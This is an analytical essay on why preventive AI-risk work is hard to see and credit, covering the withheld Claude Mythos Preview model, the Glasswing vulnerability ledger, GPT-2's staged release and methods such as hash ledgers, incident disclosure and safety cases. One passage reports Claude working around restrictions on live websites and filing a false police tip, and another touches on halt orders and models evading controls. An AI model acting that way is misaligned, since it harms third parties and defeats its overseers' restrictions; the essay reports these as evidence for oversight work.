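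Officials have manipulated error counts. In 2008 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that managers at a Dallas–Fort Worth air traffic facility had misclassified 62 events, blaming pilots for controllers' errors or recording that nothing had gone wrong. By then the FAA was introducing a confidential reporting program for controllers. Recorded controller errors rose 53 percent between 2009 and 2010, which the FAA attributed to better reporting. But the inspector general pointed out that errors also rose 39 percent at centers where computers had long detected them automatically. Records that don't rely on people to report errors are harder to manipulate, and comparing them with voluntary reports helps show whether the danger has changed.

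Even good records help prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about a mile of each other near the airport. In 85 of these cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

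## AI risk: what quiet success would look like and who would credit it

Investigators could count the close encounters near Reagan National Airport because radar had recorded them. People who try to prevent harm from AI rarely have such a record. Suppose a chatbot's safeguard blocks 10,000 requests a month for help breaking into computers. If 50 came from people who meant to attack someone, and ten of those would have succeeded with the chatbot's help, the safeguard prevents ten break-ins a month. The company's log shows only 10,000 blocked requests, so nobody can tell which ten would have led to break-ins. The students and security engineers who sent most of the requests may complain about being blocked.

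The benefit of fixing a software flaw before an attacker finds it is just as hard to see, because users notice only another update. When a company delays or restricts a powerful model, customers notice only that they can't buy it.

Other AI risk work leaves something people can inspect, such as a published test result, a law, or a government institute that examines new models. Prevention also becomes visible when someone has already attempted the harm. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a bank that used one of the company's models to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Because the criminal had attempted a specific transfer, the bank knew how much it had nearly lost. Bueno de Mesquita's model of counterterrorism suggests that governments and companies will favor work that others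 can see, but applying it to AI is an inference, not a measured result.

### Restricting Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model and up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted the defenders to fix their software first.

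By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Outsiders can't check most of this work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix what they find in their own programs. The public record covers only open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for that part of the project, which on November 2 were as follows:

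| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, sets 217 fixes against all 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6 percent, and calls the result "a staggering failure". According to Cornelißen, the 217 are flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every fix that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. VulnCheck's rate also counts more than 30,000 findings that nobody had yet reported, which maintainers had no chance to fix. VulnCheck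 sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject too.

VulnCheck's point about speed is better supported. Between September 8 and November 2, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Anthropic agrees that people can't check and repair flaws as fast as its models find them, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. In October, Anthropic widened access to its security models, but Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that repair was still the bottleneck.

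Unchecked reports make this worse. Some of the 3,635 reports that maintainers had acknowledged by November came straight from Anthropic without an outside firm's review, often because the maintainers had asked for them that way. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe security flaws. They judged six to be minor and had yet to assess nine. The more time maintainers spend sorting such reports, the less they have to improve their code, which is how a capability trap begins.

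### Whether the danger was exaggerated

Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, since an attacker needs both.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in earlier models, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, an older Claude model had turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. That figure came from Anthropic, but *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also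 reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025. But they were spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, which earlier AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype" and that if everyone had them, organizations would need to patch their software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

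Skeptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is still some evidence against an imminent disaster, but GPT-5.5 is the less capable model.

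On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus observes that the world had not ended and treats the release as proof of a marketing routine, which he sums up as "scare, hype, release". The two quiet months are weak evidence for this, because the earlier model was restricted throughout. Nothing would have happened whether the danger was invented or the restriction had prevented it.

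Some observers thought the warning could be both good publicity and correct. The Decoder quotes the software developer Simon Willison as saying that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution to be warranted. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, responding to the charge that he had been alarmist about the model, put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

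### What later attacks can and cannot show

On November 3, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the surge in discovered ones (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring.

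These figures show that AI-assisted attacks were a real danger but are a poor test of Glasswing. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers seen in Britain combined hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to others. They exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and unprotected connections, and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. The attacks did not require Mythos Preview, and fixing obscure flaws in Firefox would not have prevented them.

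Even figures on the right kind of attack would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without Glasswing. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws it traced to Anthropic, or 0.45 percent, and treats this as a reason to doubt the danger. The share for all flaws recorded in 2026 was about 1.4 percent, which would be about six of 442 ordinary flaws. The lower share could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers repaired them before attackers learned of them. The numbers are also small, and attackers have had only a few months to exploit the newest flaws.

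Comparing open-source projects with one another would be more informative. Anthropic can't have every finding checked at once, so some projects get their reports months before others. If it chose the order by lottery, researchers could wait until equally capable models were widely available, then compare the number of attacks on projects that got reports early with the number on those that got them late. Comparing Glasswing's partners with other companies would be less reliable, because the partners are unusually attractive targets and have unusually good security teams.

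Researchers could also measure how often other people find the same flaws. By November the ledger listed about 1,650 findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck suspects that in many cases someone else had found and fixed the flaw while Anthropic's report was pending. If so, attackers could probably have found some of these flaws too, which makes the danger more credible. But other defenders would also have fixed some of them without Glasswing.

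### The precedent of GPT-2

Seven years earlier, OpenAI had restricted a model for similar reasons, and the outcome is now much clearer. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write passable prose, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions over the following months. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) says that misuse of the version then available, or a worrying finding by a research partner, could still change the release plan.

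OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the model's writing was. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so withholding it any longer would have protected people from very little. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

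The quiet months before November could not show whether the restriction had worked. The years afterward are better evidence, because OpenAI had lifted the restriction. By 2024 anyone could train a comparable model for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*), and much larger models were freely available. If GPT-2 itself had been very dangerous, someone would probably have done serious damage with it by then. The restriction was also easy to get around. The engineer Chip Huyen said at the time that others could easily replicate the work, and The Decoder suggests that alternatives were already available when OpenAI released the full version.

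OpenAI also wanted to practice. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who ran a rival laboratory, praised the gradual release but doubted that it deserved "all the fanfare".

Clark later helped found Anthropic. Looking back in 2024, he wrote that well-founded forecasts of AI harms eventually come true, but that forecasters have "a poor record" of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. That fairly describes GPT-2, but it also suits forecasters, because a prediction with no date or scale can never be proved wrong.

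Mythos Preview is a stronger case for caution because testers saw it produce working attacks on real software. But its later history will be harder to interpret because, while OpenAI eventually removed its restriction entirely, Anthropic replaced its own with safeguards that may themselves be preventing harm.

### Arguments about warnings and false alarms

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks successful safeguards could cause political trouble for the people who want more of them. Many campaigners expect a frightening but limited accident to win support for their proposals. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he argues that safeguards may prevent those accidents. The safeguards would stop casual troublemakers but not a determined, well-funded group, so the first serious misuse of AI might also be very large. Leicht also expects near misses to have little effect, because few make national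 headlines.

The attacks of autumn 2026 partly contradict this. Small and medium-sized harms appeared because attackers could use open models that lacked the safeguards. Leicht had allowed for that possibility. His prediction that governments would treat AI-assisted hacking mainly as a matter of computer security looks sounder. Britain's cyber agency did advise organizations to strengthen their ordinary defenses.

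Writers on AI safety forums often cite Y2K, expecting that if safety work succeeds, people will say there was never a problem. Some blame poor communication for the public's view of Y2K, since people heard far more about the feared failures than about the repairs. Others reply that Y2K is a poor comparison because programmers knew how to fix the fault, while researchers don't agree on how to control an AI system much more capable than people. The comparison could also backfire, because most Americans now think Y2K was exaggerated.

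Critics make the opposite complaint, that campaigners keep predicting disasters that don't happen. They often cite proposals to regulate models that turned out to be harmless. Proposing a regulation is different from predicting a disaster, and it can be right to prepare for a catastrophe that probably won't come, as with swine flu in 1976. But campaigners who never state a probability can't use this defense convincingly, because nobody can check whether their warnings come true as often as they should.

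Another objection is that the precautions could do harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They believe that people can keep control of it without drastic policies and that, if so, such policies would make matters much worse. They favor reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. Fixing software flaws is worthwhile on both their view and Anthropic's, but a ban on training powerful models makes sense only if the danger is extreme.

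The most common suspicion about AI companies' warnings is that they serve the companies' own interests. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. The worry is reasonable because large companies can afford to comply with rules that might ruin a small competitor. But a company can also profit from a true warning, so a financial motive does not show that the danger is invented.

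The fact that restricting a model costs money does not settle the matter either. Anthropic gave up two months of sales, but Marcus notes that its valuation rose sharply after the warning. Tests by people with no stake in the result are better evidence than guesses about the company's motives.

### How far the findings about disasters apply

Much of what researchers know about incentives for prevention comes from studies of floods, vaccines and factories, and only some of it is matched by similar evidence about AI.

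| Finding from other fields | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|
| Testers can reveal a danger before it does harm | Measured, in tests of Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws |
| Urgent work displaces prevention | Maintainers describe being overloaded, but the effect on their other work is an inference |
| Voters reward relief and not preparedness | Inference, because the polls measure worry about AI and not votes |
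| People favor prevention once they know about it | Inference from surveys about natural disasters |
| A quiet outcome makes people doubt the danger | Individual examples such as Marcus, but no measured change in public opinion |

The incentive could be even weaker for AI than in these fields, because nobody knows when a catastrophe would happen. Managers paid for the Y2K repair partly because they knew when the fault would occur. With AI, an official or executive can always leave the problem to a successor. Release dates may partly make up for this, since a company has to decide by a certain day whether a new model is safe enough to sell, and staff can insist on tests before then. That creates pressure to check each model, but not to prepare for dangers several models away.

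People may also disagree about whether AI caused a harm. The cause of flood damage is obvious, but a company whose files have been stolen may not learn for months whether the thief used AI. Leicht points out that an AI-assisted attack can look like the work of an unusually skilled group. Voters can hardly reward a politician for reducing AI harms if they don't know which harms AI caused.

In the worst case, nobody would be left to provide relief. Kind (2025), in *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, imagines a civilization that ignores asteroids. As long as none hits, its policy looks successful, and if one does, nobody survives to see that the policy failed. With a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, such a civilization has about a 60 percent chance of lasting 50 years. If it does, its history will look the same as that of a civilization that was never in danger, so surviving a long time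 does little to justify neglecting the risk.

Extinction would also remove the electoral penalty, because no voters would survive to impose it. In the formal models, that penalty is the main reason a career-minded official prevents a disaster. Without it, the only motives left are the official's conscience and own wish to live. Smaller AI harms are more like floods, in that a government can compensate victims of fraud or workers who lose their jobs. If voters reward those payments as they reward disaster relief, officials may again have less reason to invest in prevention.

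The companies that warn about AI also sell it. Y2K consultants and some pandemic advisers had conflicts of interest too, but the AI companies' conflict is even more awkward because they are building the technology they warn about.

### Demand that already exists

Many people are already worried about AI, before any catastrophe has happened, so a simple story of neglect does not fit it well. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 percent of registered voters said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 34 percent said the reverse.

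People who worry about AI because they fear for their jobs or their children may not care about other kinds of prevention, such as restricting models that can hack. They may also expect slower progress than developers do. In surveys that Anthropic conducted in August 2026, 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of the company's staff who responded. Someone who thinks such systems are decades away has less reason to pay for protection against them now.

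President Donald Trump's response to AI risk was inconsistent in the autumn of 2026, and his tone changed more than his policy. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg).

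In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. It has not become law. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that international principles should come before a British law.

These statements suggest that politicians see some advantage in taking a position on AI risk. They are weak evidence that quiet work will get support, because speeches, bills and task forces are all visible. It is also unclear from the timing what prompted the politicians, because reports of AI-assisted attacks, warnings from the companies and public worry all increased within a few months of one another.

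### Making prevention visible

Anthropic's ledger offers a way to prove, without helping attackers, that preventive work took place. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from a description of the flaw that nobody can use to recover the description. Once maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, Anthropic publishes the description, and anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches. A match shows that Anthropic did not invent the finding later. Engineers can then judge how serious the flaw was, but not whether an attacker would have found it.

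Companies can also disclose incidents that caused little or no harm. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, often by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like near misses in aviation, such incidents are evidence of a real danger and don't depend on anyone's forecast.

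Disclosure exposes the company to criticism, however. The Philadelphia police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". A competitor that had the same problem and said nothing would have looked safer. Pilots who report their mistakes to NASA get anonymity and usually escape a penalty, whereas Anthropic reported under its own name. If only the most open companies disclose incidents, the public may conclude that they are the most dangerous.

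Outside testers can reduce reliance on a company's word. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also said an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated this acceleration, a correction nobody without access could have made. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

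Tests also give officials something to act on in a quiet year, as inspections of Dutch dikes do. Clark, who came to distrust policies built on one confident forecast, still wants governments to track what AI systems can do and how people use them (*GPT2 five years on*). Such measurements can show that a danger is growing before it has hurt anyone, or that it is smaller than expected, as the Cornell ratings did for the full version of GPT-2.

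A safety case goes further than a test result: it is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases and now reviewed each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. It also said that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

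Outsiders could check a claim like that before an emergency by giving the order and timing the response. Other claims in a safety case are harder to check, such as a claim that a model would not try to evade its controls. A company that writes its own case has a reason to choose evidence that favors release. Publishing the case would let critics look for omissions, though some details would also help attackers. An independent reviewer with full access could examine those details in private and publish a verdict, but the public would have to trust the reviewer, as it has to trust METR.
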